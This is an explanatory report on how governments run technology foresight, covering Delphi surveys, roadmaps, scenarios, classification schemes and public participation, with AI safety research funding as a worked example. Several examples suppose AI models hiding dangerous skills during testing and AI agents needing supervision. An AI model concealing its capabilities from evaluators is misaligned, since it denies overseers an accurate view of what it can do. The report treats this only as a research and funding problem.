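# How governments can organise foresight for AI and other fast-moving dual-use technologies

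## What is technology foresight, and why is AI a hard case?

Technology foresight is the systematic, participatory study of alternative technological futures to inform present decisions. Governments are among its main sponsors and use it to divide research budgets, draw up national technology plans and decide which risks to prepare for early. Japan was the first country to do it regularly. Its government has surveyed experts about the coming decades of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971.

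*Mutual Learning Exercise on R&I Foresight* (Daheim, 2023), a paper for the European Commission, lists three features that usually distinguish foresight from other thinking about the future. Foresight works systematically through several futures, which may include possible, plausible and desirable ones. It aims at action, so someone making a decision should be able to use the result. It is also participatory, drawing on people beyond the usual circle of advisers. A consultant's private memo on the future of computer chips might be systematic and aimed at action, but it would not be participatory.

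Older definitions of foresight had a narrower purpose. *Foresight*, a history of the field (Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues, 2024), quotes one from 1995 that ties foresight to finding the research and technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits". That definition leaves out harm, which is a serious omission for a technology that could also be turned into a weapon.

A forecast, by contrast, is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, by a given date, and events can prove it wrong. A foresight exercise may use forecasts, but it considers several possible futures and succeeds if it improves a decision. Cuhls and colleagues note that people in many parts of the world still use the two words for the same activity.

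Technology assessment starts from a particular technology and examines how it, or the directions it might take, would affect the economy and society. Daheim calls the border with foresight blurry, and some of the difference is only in name. According to *Schwerpunktthema*, an article from a journal issue on foresight, the word "foresight" often caught on in countries where technology assessment had never become established. In Britain in the mid-1990s, the term "technology assessment" was in disrepute, perhaps because critics mocked it as "technology arrestment".

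Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of new technologies, threats or opportunities, and it usually feeds a foresight exercise. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the national surveys, polled its network of experts about once a year between 2020 and 2023 on the technologies they were watching, and collected more than 2,300 answers. According to *第12回科学技術予測調査* (黒木, 2025), an overview of the latest Japanese survey, NISTEP separated two groups from the second poll on: technologies that experts expect to arrive, and those that would change a great deal if they arrived but whose feasibility is still unknown. Because a scan has no fixed list of sources and no complete database, somebody has to interpret an odd result before it can be treated as a sign of anything, often in interviews or workshops.

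### Delphi surveys, roadmaps and scenarios

In a Delphi survey, organisers put questions to a panel of experts in repeated rounds and show each expert the group's answers before the next round. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, names three basic features: answers are anonymous, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and they summarise the group's opinion as a statistic. This design reduces the influence of persuasive speakers and lets experts change their minds without public embarrassment.

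The classic worked example comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and received replies from 82, across six panels. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel began by naming breakthroughs it thought necessary and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers pared these down to 49 items. In the second round, each member gave the probability that an item would arrive in each of several periods. The organisers used these probabilities to work out the year by which that member gave the item a 50 per cent chance of arriving.

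For chemical control over heredity, the median answer was 1993, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1982 and 2033. The organisers then reworded the question to ask about hereditary defects, and asked members who had given unusually early or late dates for their reasons. They shared one objection with the whole panel, which was that treatment would have to take place in the embryo, where doctors could not reach. By the last round, the median was 2000 and the middle half of the answers fell between 1990 and 2010.

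Experts can agree in this way and still be wrong. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the answers had converged partly because the wording was clearer, and they conceded that such a study could not be expected to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Experts' circumstances also affect their answers. Members of the panel on war who answered in both June 1963 and January 1964 became more hopeful between the two dates, and none of them raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years.

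The long Japanese series offers some check on results. 未来工学研究所 (2023), a research institute that re-examined the old topics, reports that earlier reviews judged about two thirds of them fully or partly realised. The figure is respectable, but it includes partial successes and counts anything realised by the date of the review, even if it came later than forecast. It is therefore a better measure of whether the experts picked achievable technologies than of whether they got the year right.

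A roadmap is a plan that links research goals to the steps, order and dates for reaching them. Companies adopted roadmaps in the 1980s and 1990s to plan for a future they thought likely or wanted, according to slides from the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024). Suppose a ministry wants inspectors to be able, by 2030, to detect dangerous skills that an AI model hides during testing. Its roadmap might have researchers build models with deliberately hidden skills in 2027, compare detection methods on those models in 2028, and have independent laboratories repeat the results in 2029. The roadmap makes it clear that a delay in building the models would delay every later step. A research agenda would list or rank the same problems without the dates.

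A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. Planners write several scenarios and test a plan against all of them, so no single scenario has to come true. Cuhls and colleagues describe an early German example, a 1973 study of waste. Its author built three futures from statistics and trends and assessed the implications of each against a list of criteria. The author then used the scenarios to make a forecast, concluding that the most likely course lay somewhere between them.

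Planners today would more often begin with critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose development nobody knows. For waste, these might be how much households buy and whether recycling is profitable. Combining two possible outcomes for each gives four scenarios, and a city considering an incinerator can ask whether it would want one in all four.

Large national exercises combine the methods. NISTEP's twelfth survey, which ran from 2022 to 2024, began with horizon scanning, followed by workshops about the futures people wanted, a Delphi survey, and scenarios.

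### From air power to national programmes

Organised foresight grew out of military planning. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces produced *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of the technologies that might matter to air power after the war. The Delphi method followed within a few years, and a later RAND critique dates its origin to the late 1940s. An early panel had seven members, four of them economists. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked them how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts. By 1964 Gordon and Helmer were applying the method to population, automation and space travel as well as weapons.

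Japan adopted Delphi for civilian science policy in 1971 and kept using it. Elsewhere, Cuhls and colleagues write, the method was forgotten after harsh criticism in 1975, although the critic objected more to how people ran the surveys than to the method itself. Japan's eleventh survey, run by NISTEP in 2019, covered 702 topics and drew answers from 6,697 people in the first round and 5,352 in the second.

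Foresight revived elsewhere around 1990. Research was getting more expensive, budgets were not keeping up, and governments wanted a defensible way to choose between fields. Germany repeated the Japanese survey, and Britain, France and South Korea also started programmes in the first half of the decade. The United States produced a list of critical technologies in 1991. By the middle of the decade, countries had enough experience to compare, and the OECD's *Special Issue on Government Technology Foresight Exercises* (1995) covered six countries and examined, among other things, how reliable the results were. A 1999 review, *National Technology Foresight Activities Around the Globe*, called Delphi the backbone of foresight projects.

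Some programmes have since broadened. Action Foresight's *Science, Technology and Innovation Foresight (STIF)* describes a move from experts estimating dates to exercises that involve more of the people a technology affects. But the programmes' institutional habits date from when governments built them to find and fund promising research, on a cycle of several years.

### Two meanings of dual-use

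"Dual-use" has two senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. Export-control officials use it for technology that has both civil and military uses. For example, an image-recognition program that finds diseased crops in aerial photographs can be retrained on other data to find vehicles on a battlefield.

In biology, "dual-use" more often means research that can help or harm, whoever uses it. In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. From this work, health agencies learned which mutations to watch for in nature, but anyone who wanted to make a more contagious virus also gained a place to start.

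AI is dual-use in both senses, but the choice of meaning affects who takes part in foresight. Defence and trade ministries will expect to run the exercise if the worry is military use, while health agencies, police forces, research funders and universities also have a claim to take part if the worry is harm from any source.

### What makes AI hard

The first difficulty is that the capabilities of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, change within months, while national surveys take longer. In the twelfth Japanese survey, for example, respondents had from 20 June to 31 July 2024 to complete the first questionnaire, on about 836 topics reaching out to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for participants, *【アンケート】第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). NISTEP published the Delphi results in May 2025 and, as the science journalist 小岩井 (2026) reports,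 the general report in March 2026. First-round answers were therefore most of a year old when the results came out, and more than a year and a half old when the general report did. The delay probably did little damage for one of the most highly ranked topics, technology that warns of a river levee about to fail, but several generations of frontier AI models had been released and replaced in that time.

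The choice of topics also becomes dated. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the whole Japanese series for topics that mention AI by name. They found 13 in the 1987 survey, one in 2005 and none in 2010, the year from which they date the current AI boom. The count then rose from 6 in 2015 to 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Panels settle the topics some years before publication, so the lists reflect the interests of a slightly earlier period. A keyword search will miss topics that cover the same techniques under another name, so the zero probably overstates how much the 2010 survey overlooked AI. Even so, the 2010 list would have given a government very little early warning about AI.

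Knowledge about AI capabilities also helps both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software is useful to the engineer who repairs them and to the intruder who exploits them before they are fixed. An exercise that asks experts to describe the most dangerous things such systems could soon do, and then publishes the answers, may inform both. Foresight practitioners have generally valued wide participation and publication, but both carry security risks when the subject is AI.

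A few companies also hold much of the evidence, including how their unreleased models behave, what went wrong in testing and what they plan to build next. Gordon and Helmer could find informed people more easily. Of their 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. A government convening a panel on frontier AI can invite company researchers, but they may not be free to say what they know, and the panel's outside experts may be reasoning from models that the companies have already replaced.

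These difficulties directly affect AI safety research, the study of how to measure, prevent and contain harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. The field covers tests for dangerous capabilities, training methods that make systems follow their instructions, attempts to interpret a model's internal workings, safeguards against misuse, and ways of supervising systems that act on their own. General surveys include little of this work. Most of the AI topics that 岸本 and 富澤 list from the 2025 survey are applications in farming, medicine, construction and office work. Only a handful concern safety, including curbing the spread of false information, AI that can explain its judgements, and measures to prepare for an AI that surpasses humans.

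Governments have practical reasons to steer this research. A company that develops a good safety method pays the whole cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit, so companies left to themselves will probably do too little. Regulators need tests that do not rely on a company's own claims. Public money for the field is limited, so someone has to set priorities.

The objection is that officials know less than the laboratories do, and may commit funds for years to problems that the next models make irrelevant. Gordon and Helmer answered a version of this in 1964. They argued that long-range plans rest on somebody's guess about the future in any case, so it is better to gather guesses systematically from people who know the subject. Their argument still seems right for AI, provided the guesses are gathered while they are still useful, which Gordon and Helmer hardly had to consider.

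## How are foresight exercises classified by purpose?

Researchers who compared national foresight exercises used to sort them mostly by their main method. Gavigan and Scapolo (1999) instead organised *A comparison of national foresight exercises* by objective, and looked at how the objective affected the choice of method. Starting with the objective is more useful to someone planning an exercise. A ministry can run a Delphi survey to find out when experts expect a technology to arrive, or to build support for a programme it is already leaning towards. The questionnaires may look alike, but the ministry would invite different people and judge success differently.

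### Porter's nine dimensions

Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, gives nine dimensions for describing an exercise. He starts from American practice, where purposes vary widely. During the 1990s, US officials drew up lists of critical technologies to steer research money towards economically important fields, although the lists' main effect was to raise awareness. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote studies for Congress on legislators' options. Department of Energy officials and companies jointly set research goals in eight industry roadmaps reaching to 2020.

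Six of the nine dimensions concern content and three concern process. An analyst classifies an exercise by picking one value for each dimension. The last column of the table shows the values for Proteus, a project by a US intelligence agency.

| Group | Dimension | Possible values | Proteus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Motivation | Extrapolative; normative | Extrapolative |
| Content | Drivers | Science; technology; innovation; context | Context |
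| Content | Scope | Single topic or technology; multiple technologies; wide-ranging planning | Probably wide-ranging planning |
| Content | Locus | Institution; sector; nation or region; global | Global |
| Content | Time horizon | Short (1–2 years); mid-range (3–10 years); long (15 years or more) | Long |
| Content | Purpose | Informational; action-oriented | Informational |
| Process | Target users | Few and knowledgeable; diverse | Probably few and knowledgeable |
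| Process | Participation | Narrow mix, closed process; intermediate; diverse mix, representative process | Intermediate |
| Process | Study duration | Days; months; years | At least months |

An extrapolative exercise aims to anticipate possible changes, while a normative one starts from a future that people want. Exercises also differ in their locus, meaning whose future is under study, and in their drivers, meaning what the organisers expect to cause the change: scientific discoveries, the development of a technology, innovation in products and markets, or the wider social, economic and environmental context. An informational exercise should improve its users' understanding, while an action-oriented one should help them choose between policies.

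The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, began Proteus in 1998 to find alternatives to Cold War ways of thinking about intelligence. Deloitte Consulting supplied the scenario method. Intelligence professionals and outsiders helped write five scenarios of the world in 2020 during three workshops, and the project also produced nine "insights" for planners. In one scenario, called Amazon.plague, mutating viruses spread around the world, trade shrinks, governments turn authoritarian or chaotic, and people rely on information networks because they meet less. The real 2020 resembled this scenario in some respects, so it was evidently worth preparing for, although the resemblance doesn't show that the writers were good forecasters, since they wrote four other futures for the same year.

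Porter calls the project extrapolative because its participants tried to anticipate the world their agencies might face rather than describe one they wanted. He names context as the driver because the scenarios depend more on society, the economy and the environment than on advances in technology. The locus was global, and the 22-year horizon counts as long. The purpose was informational, since later stages aimed to share the new thinking with other agencies. Porter describes the process as quite diverse but not broadly representative, which matches the intermediate value for participation. The project's history suggests the remaining three values. The scope was wide because participants considered intelligence needs and many technologies together. The users were mainly intelligence agencies, and the three workshops and follow-on work must have taken at least months.

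Porter classes OTA's 1980 study of supersonic airliners very differently, as normative, driven by technology, national, action-oriented and written for diverse users. Congress had to consider whether the United States should keep supporting the development of such aircraft, so the analysts needed to compare policies, for which five imagined scenarios would have been of little help.

The scheme has some weaknesses. Porter concedes that the OTA study examined both what would happen and what should happen, yet the typology allows only one value for motivation. An exercise looking twelve years ahead falls between the mid-range and long horizons. The values can also be combined in 10,368 ways, far too many to match a method to each. Porter instead lists 13 families of method and gives advice one dimension at a time.

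For an action-oriented exercise, he recommends creative techniques to widen the list of options, then methods such as cost-benefit analysis to show the advantages and drawbacks of each. When science drives the change, breakthroughs can come suddenly, so he puts more weight on monitoring and quick work than on trend lines. When context drives it, scenarios and non-technical expertise become important. Trend analysis becomes very unreliable over long periods. Elaborate computer models are poorly suited to an inclusive process unless the organisers can explain them simply.

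Porter also thinks that practitioners put far too much into analysis and too little into communicating the results. One reason people gave for ending OTA's funding was that its studies took too long for the legislative timetable, and Porter concludes from this that late results are "essentially worthless". That is about right for a study meant to settle a vote, but it seems too harsh for one meant only to inform, because readers can still learn from it afterwards.

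### Six functions and the tensions between them

Porter's purpose dimension has only two values, and much of what governments want from foresight fits neither. *The impact of foresight on policy-making* (Da Costa, Warnke and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes six functions of foresight. Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that AI developers must report serious incidents.

The first function is to inform policy by showing officials what kinds of incident may occur and what they could do about them. The second is to ease implementation. The developers, insurers and inspectors who will work with a new rule meet early and reach a shared view of the problem, so the rule meets less resistance later. The third is to embed participation by giving civil society a regular part in policymaking, which can make the process more open and legitimate. The fourth is to support policy definition. This goes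 further than informing policy because participants and officials turn the findings into specific options, such as a three-day or fifteen-day deadline for reporting an incident.

The other two functions concern the government itself. Reconfiguring the policy system means changing institutions to deal with long-term problems. For example, the ministry might discover that three departments each assumed another was collecting incident reports, and set up a joint office. The symbolic function is to show the public that the government is looking ahead and basing its decisions on evidence. This matters because a government needs people's confidence when it asks them to accept an unfamiliar rule.

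Da Costa and colleagues also discuss tensions between the functions. In the reporting example, the organisers should look for awkward facts to inform the ministry well, including companies' past failures to report, but they need those same companies' goodwill to ease implementation. Wide participation brings in more concerns and options, most of which somebody has to drop when defining policy. The symbolic function raises a different problem, because an exercise can serve it even if no official ever uses the findings. A ministry that mainly wants to appear to be doing foresight has little reason to do more than publish a report.

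Foresight exercises are more likely to disappoint when organisers promise several of these functions at once. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) warns against hype about what foresight can deliver and the disappointment that follows.

Da Costa and colleagues propose adaptive foresight, in which each phase of an exercise has its own function, so that nobody has to be frank and diplomatic at the same meeting. The ministry might begin with an open phase in which participants only inform it and are free to contradict each other. A smaller group could then work with officials on the wording of the rule. Once the ministry had decided, it could bring developers and inspectors together to prepare for the start date.

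People who took part in the open phase may think they were promised a share in the decision, and resent it when a smaller group decides without them. Organisers can reduce this resentment by telling participants at the start which phase they are joining and what will happen to their contributions.

### What the programme is for: Havas's three types

Governments can fund two programmes with the same function for quite different reasons. *Governing policy processes and foresight* (Havas, 2011) divides national programmes into three ideal types by focus: science and technology, techno-economic, and societal. The types differ in what the organisers want to achieve and whom they invite.

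In a science-and-technology programme, researchers and ministries choose priorities by the logic of scientific discovery. They hope for scientific excellence and national prestige, and often assume that economic benefits will follow. Havas gives Turkey's Vision 2023 as an example.

A techno-economic programme also involves business people and looks for research that will make companies more competitive. The case for public involvement is market failure, in that a company does less research than society would want because it cannot capture all the benefits. Britain's first programme, from 1994 to 1999, was of this type and had panels on sectors including chemicals, financial services and retailing.

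A societal programme starts from a problem such as ageing or crime and brings in social groups as well. Its organisers look for useful research, but they may also recommend policies unrelated to research. Havas calls the rationale systemic failure, meaning that existing rules, organisations and the links between them are not good enough to deal with the problem. He classifies Hungary's 1998–2000 programme and Britain's second round (1999–2002) as societal.

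Foresight programmes of different types can cover the same subject. Havas shows this with information and communication technology, which every type covers. A science-and-technology programme would concentrate on technical possibilities over some 20 to 25 years, and might mention their overall effect on society. A techno-economic programme would usually look 10 to 15 years ahead and pay much more attention to markets. Participants in a societal programme would ask which groups the technology might exclude and how social needs might shape it, and their time horizon would depend on how long the desired change would take.

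Real programmes fit these categories less neatly. Britain's second round had three thematic panels, on ageing, crime prevention and manufacturing, and eleven sector panels, including chemicals and financial services again. Havas expects such mixtures but recommends putting one rationale first. Otherwise, he argues, the objectives will conflict with the methods, the participants will conflict with each other, and the programme may fall apart. He adds that some tension helps to produce new ideas.

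The rationale a government adopts for AI safety research affects the kind of foresight programme it sets up. The usual argument for public funding is that companies left to themselves will do too little. This is a market-failure argument, and taken alone it would lead a government towards a techno-economic programme that involves developers and has competitiveness among its aims. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people who neither built nor bought it, and the best remedy might be an inspectorate or a change in the law. A societal programme can recommend such measures. It would still need the developers' technical knowledge, but it would have less reason to let their commercial interests determine which questions it covers.

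### The VTT framework

National programmes are large and rare, and much foresight takes place in smaller projects that an organisation runs in parallel. *Management of foresight portfolio* (Könnölä, Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2009) presents a framework for such projects at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, meant to help design individual projects and manage them together. The same researchers describe the framework's four dimensions in a chapter of *Recent Developments in Foresight Methodologies* (Giaoutzi and Sapio, 2013).

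The first dimension is the outcome. An informative project improves people's understanding and may prepare them better, but nobody expects it to lead to a specific action. An instrumental project also supports a decision that the organisers can foresee, such as the allocation of a research budget. The second dimension separates consensual projects, which seek a common view of priorities and future actions, from diverse ones, which bring out competing views and alternative futures.

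The third dimension is management. In a fixed process, the coordinators set the scope and methods at the start and keep control, as they often do in a Delphi survey. In an autonomous process, the participants lead and the work changes as it goes along. The fourth dimension is whether the organisers open the process to all interested parties or limit it to selected participants.

The researchers then used the framework to classify 16 of their own recent projects, of which 13 were informative and only three were instrumental. Two of the three sought consensus, and the third, a roadmap for VTT's water research, had diverse views. Its organisers had first planned to set agreed priorities, as in VTT's roadmap for security research, but they found that the experts disagreed about both VTT's expertise and the market. They therefore mapped the differences and identified a range of separate project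 plans.

The sample comes from one organisation, and its own staff did the classifying. Still, the chapter raises a reasonable question about why the group had so little experience of presenting disagreement to people about to make a decision. Decision-makers may prefer agreed advice because it is easier to defend. Consensus may also suit the way many projects run, since the VTT projects that sought it also tended to have a fixed process.

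An informative design can also keep decision-makers away. Two of the VTT projects studied hydrogen energy, one across five Nordic countries and one in Finland as part of a European project. The organisers made specific efforts to involve policymakers but had limited immediate success. The chapter in Giaoutzi and Sapio suggests that this was partly because policymakers did not see the projects as part of making policy. It adds that such work may still influence them indirectly in the longer term.

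Consensus also has drawbacks, even for a government that needs a decision. According to the same chapter, agreeing on priorities can remove options that would have challenged established approaches, and efforts to build networks can reinforce existing ones. A shared vision may be conservative and so abstract that nobody is responsible for carrying it out. The researchers recommend building projects from modules that organisers can adjust to the circumstances. This resembles adaptive foresight, although the modules do not each need a different function.

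A later classification, *Six foresight frames*, sorts policy foresight by how unpredictable people think the future is and how much they want to change it. The VTT dimensions leave out perceived unpredictability, but two ministries facing the same budget decision would need different exercises if one thought it could extrapolate from the last five years and the other did not.

### One funding question, two designs

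Suppose a ministry has 60 million euros to spend on AI safety research over three years and wants to know how to divide it between two fields with a strong claim to the money. One develops tests that detect dangerous skills a model hides. The other develops ways to supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

If the purpose is to inform, the organisers could ask what would have to happen for each field to be the more important one in three years. They should not ask for a division. A Policy Delphi would suit this question. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which applied the method to European AI governance, explains that a traditional Delphi aims at forecasts and consensus, while a Policy Delphi maps disagreements, the assumptions behind them and the available options. In the first round, panel members would give their reasons for favouring either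 field. In the second, each would rate the others' arguments and say which assumption they doubted. The organisers would keep the minority positions and not try to bring the panel to a median.

The panel might agree about the dangers but disagree about what companies will do unprompted. Some members expect developers to pay for the supervision of agents anyway, because customers will not buy agents they cannot control. Others think customers will accept very little control. The ministry then knows what to find out next, perhaps by looking at what developers now spend. Researchers who hope to receive the money can take part fully, provided the ministry knows who they are, because nobody is counting votes. The exercise has succeeded if officials understand the choice better, even if they have not made it.

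If the purpose is to reach a decision, the organisers should work backwards from the date the budget closes. They need a short list of options and an official with the authority to choose. Before anyone starts scoring, they should follow Porter's advice about widening the options. One session might produce an idea that neither field's supporters would have proposed, such as holding back 20 million euros for a year. The ministry can then compare the options by multicriteria analysis, in which people score each option against several criteria and weight the criteria by importance. The table shows a simple version, with invented scores out of ten, for deciding which field gets the larger share of what remains.

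| Criterion | Weight | Tests for hidden skills | Supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if the research succeeds | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| Chance of usable results within three years | 30% | 8 | 4 |
| Neglect by companies | 20% | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Hidden-skill tests score 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, so supervision of agents ranks first with 6.9. If the ministry swaps the first two weights, giving quick results 50 per cent and avoided harm 30 per cent, the tests rank first by 6.8 to 5.9. With the weight on neglect held at 20 per cent, the tests lead when the weight on avoided harm is below about 43 per cent.

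The ministry should therefore settle the weights before it sees any scores, and should publish how far the weights could change without changing the result. The minister should decide how much quick results matter compared with avoided harm, because that is a political judgement. Technical experts can estimate the scores. Researchers who stand to gain can submit evidence but should not do the scoring.

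In the VTT framework's terms, the informing design is informative and diverse, and the organisers can let participants change its course. The deciding design is instrumental and needs a fixed process. It does not need full consensus, because the minister can choose after hearing that the experts still disagree.

Informing and deciding designs each work poorly for the other's purpose. A careful account of the panel's disagreements is little help to a minister a week before the budget closes. Weighted scores can make a poorly understood question look settled, particularly when they are reported to one decimal place. If the ministry has enough time, it can follow the adaptive approach and run the informing phase first, so that the panel's disagreements shape the options and criteria for the decision. If it has only a few weeks, it should run the deciding design alone and hold back part of the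 money.

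## What do breadth and depth of participation mean, and what does each add?

Breadth of participation means how many kinds of people and organisations take part in a foresight exercise. Depth means how much they shape its questions, analysis and conclusions, from sending a comment to sharing the decision. Porter's typology combines the two in a single dimension, but they can vary separately. For example, participation is broad but shallow when a ministry invites comments from the whole country and ignores them, and narrow but deep when it lets six professors write its research strategy.

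Breadth depends more on how varied the participants are than on how many take part. Japan's national surveys draw answers from thousands of people, but they are surveys of experts, and 45 people who reflect the general population may be a broader group. Participation is deeper when people have more influence over the exercise, which the time they spend on it doesn't reliably show. People who spend an afternoon choosing the questions may have more influence than people who spend a week discussing questions that someone else chose.

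### Four kinds of exercise

Splitting each dimension in two gives a grid with four cells.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Expert questionnaire, such as a European Delphi survey on supply-chain security | Closed expert panel, such as the opening workshop of a British project on AI skills |
| Broad | Open call for comments, such as a US request for comment on open AI models | Citizens' deliberation, such as the British project's public dialogue |

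Of the 754 experts invited to the Delphi survey, 80 took part. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) reports that the survey was the project's only input from outside stakeholders. Experts in such a survey can change the estimates but usually have little say over how the organisers use them.

The closed workshop began a project on the AI skills that people in Britain will need over the next ten years. As Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues explain in *AI Skills for Life and Work* (2026), people from industry and government met to discuss the research questions, what the project should leave out and which outputs would be most useful. Everyone who joined later worked within limits that this group had helped to set.

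The US request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and concerned AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are publicly available. Anyone could reply, but officials decided what to do with the replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares this request with consultations in Colombia and Australia, and its subtitle states that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns about AI.

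In the public dialogue, 45 members of the public discussed how AI might change daily life, drafted scenarios and helped to write policy options.

Some exercises do not fit into one cell. The same British project included a Delphi study, which Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) report in their part of *AI Skills for Life and Work*. They interviewed 22 AI experts for an hour each, drew up a list of issues from the interviews, and then sent the experts a questionnaire. The experts influenced the questions as well as the answers, so the study falls between a questionnaire and a panel.

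### Who takes part, and why organisers invite them

Two reviews describe in some detail how participation works in practice. Andersen and colleagues searched for articles on participatory scenario projects from 2003 to 2016. They found 198, judged 95 relevant, and kept the 30 that described the participants, their functions and the methods well enough to compare. All 30 projects were European or focused on Europe. Most dealt with land, water, energy or cities, and none was about AI.

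In *Public participation in futuring*, Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen (2024) searched 933 papers for participation by members of the public. Of these papers, 191 described an actual participatory exercise, and only 85 of those 191 described people taking part as citizens, residents or other non-experts. The other 106, more than half, therefore seem to have involved only experts and other professionals.

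In the European projects, too, the most common participants were professionals from organisations with an interest in the topic. Only five of the 30 projects explicitly reported including citizens, and some of those citizens were not typical of the public. A project on a Swiss mountain region chose mainly teachers and pastors. One on a Portuguese river basin invited leaders of environmental and women's groups, teachers and presidents of student associations. Both used "snowball" recruitment, in which participants suggest others, and this helps explain why community leaders were prominent.

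CLIMSAVE, a European project on freshwater, chose its participants more carefully. Its researchers listed the groups that affected the topic or were affected by it, set a minimum quota for each, and only then looked for individuals. This method makes it harder for organisers to start with people they know and justify the choice afterwards.

Barendregt and colleagues found that organisers sought out particular groups, such as young people or local residents, in 54 of their 85 papers. They sought diversity in 38 and a representative sample in only 10. Some papers had more than one of these aims, and 15 gave no reason for the selection. The papers also tended to treat diversity narrowly. Fifty-nine described participants by occupation and 48 by age, but only 13 by race or ethnicity and one by social class.

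Barendregt and colleagues borrow three reasons for wide participation from the researcher Andy Stirling. The substantive reason is that participation will improve the results, the instrumental reason is that it will make the results easier to put into practice, and the normative reason is that people have a right to a say. For example, an exercise on AI agents might include call-centre workers because they know how customers trick automated systems, because their union's support would make a new rule easier to introduce, or because their jobs are at stake.

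Fifteen of the 85 papers describe organisers choosing people for their relevant non-expert knowledge, while only two mention a right to be involved. In another 13, organisers chose people likely to be affected by the outcome, which is close to the normative reason. In the wider literature on scenarios, Andersen and colleagues found that the most common argument is instrumental. People who help to build a scenario are supposed to feel they own it, and so be more willing to act on it.

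### Where participants have a say

Andersen and colleagues divide a scenario project into seven phases, and found participants in all of them:

| Phase | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Setting the stage | Started projects, suggested other participants, sat on advisory groups |
| Scanning the environment | Described current problems and identified what might drive change |
| Prioritising | Ranked the drivers, sometimes by their own criteria |
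| Creating scenarios | Supplied material for the storylines or wrote them |
| Vetting | Commented on drafts, revised them or chose between them |
| Formulating policy | Listed and ranked possible measures |
| Learning | Learned about the subject and reviewed the project team's work |

Projects mostly involved participants in the early phases, to set the agenda and to identify and rank the drivers of change, and less regularly in drawing policy conclusions. Andersen and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect their sample, since academic articles tend to focus on how a team built its scenarios. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem for the instrumental argument, because people had the least influence at the stage where their sense of ownership should matter most.

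Twenty-nine of the 30 projects used workshops, most of which had between 10 and 30 participants. Thirteen projects used interviews, eight used surveys or questionnaires, and two ran a thorough Delphi survey.

Participation can differ in depth even between projects that use the same method. In ARTEMIS, an Austrian energy project, researchers developed 16 scenarios, and participants then contributed criteria for ranking them and ranked them. In PRELUDE, a project on European land use, the European Environment Agency gave a group of stakeholders full responsibility for developing the scenarios, with only support from experts and the agency.

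Barendregt and colleagues judged depth using Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, which ranks exercises by how much power participants have over decisions. They placed 16 of the 85 exercises on the upper rungs, which Arnstein calls citizen power and which range from partnership with the organisers to full control. Another 44 fell under tokenism, where participants can speak but cannot ensure that anyone acts on what they say. The remaining 25 did not fit the ladder, mostly because their purpose was research or education. When an exercise could go on more than one rung, the reviewers chose the highest, so the count of 16 may be too high.

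In many of the tokenistic exercises, the public joined after organisers had set the goals, and experts later assessed and translated what people had produced. A 1997 paper describes scenario workshops on urban living in which officials, technology experts, residents and business people took an equal part in the discussion. Afterwards the residents had no clear way to take their ideas forward, because only the council could act on them.

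By contrast, residents of the Austrian town of Korneuburg, which appears in both reviews, persuaded the municipality to draw up a statement of aims for its urban planning. Members of the project's steering committee could vote on how the project ran.

"Tokenism" is too harsh a word for some of these exercises. Arnstein developed her ladder for planning and policy, where participants may reasonably expect to share in the decision. A ministry that wants to know how parents feel about AI tutors does not owe them a vote on the education budget, provided it tells them so at the start.

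### What depth costs: the British dialogue

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes the dialogue on AI skills that the research company Ipsos ran for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The 45 people recruited varied widely in age, ethnic and social background, education and skills. Each took part in five online workshops over four weeks, for a total of 13.5 hours. Together they spent about 600 hours, not counting the time of the moderators and the experts who gave presentations.

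The first workshop taught all participants the basics of AI. The next three covered AI in the home, leisure, transport, education, healthcare and work. For each theme, participants discussed what skills people would need in two, five and ten years. In the last workshop, they helped develop policy options and chose between them.

Participants made the choice through a "£100 test". Researchers drew up ten options from the earlier discussions, each with an illustrative price, and participants could amend or add to them. Small groups then decided what to buy with £100. The full list cost £241, so they had to give up more than half of it by value. A group that picked AI-based learning in schools (£20), community boot camps (£25), medical research (£30) and a new regulator (£18) would have £7 left, which was not enough for anything else. Because the prices were invented, the test shows which aims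 people prefer, but not whether any policy is worth its real cost.

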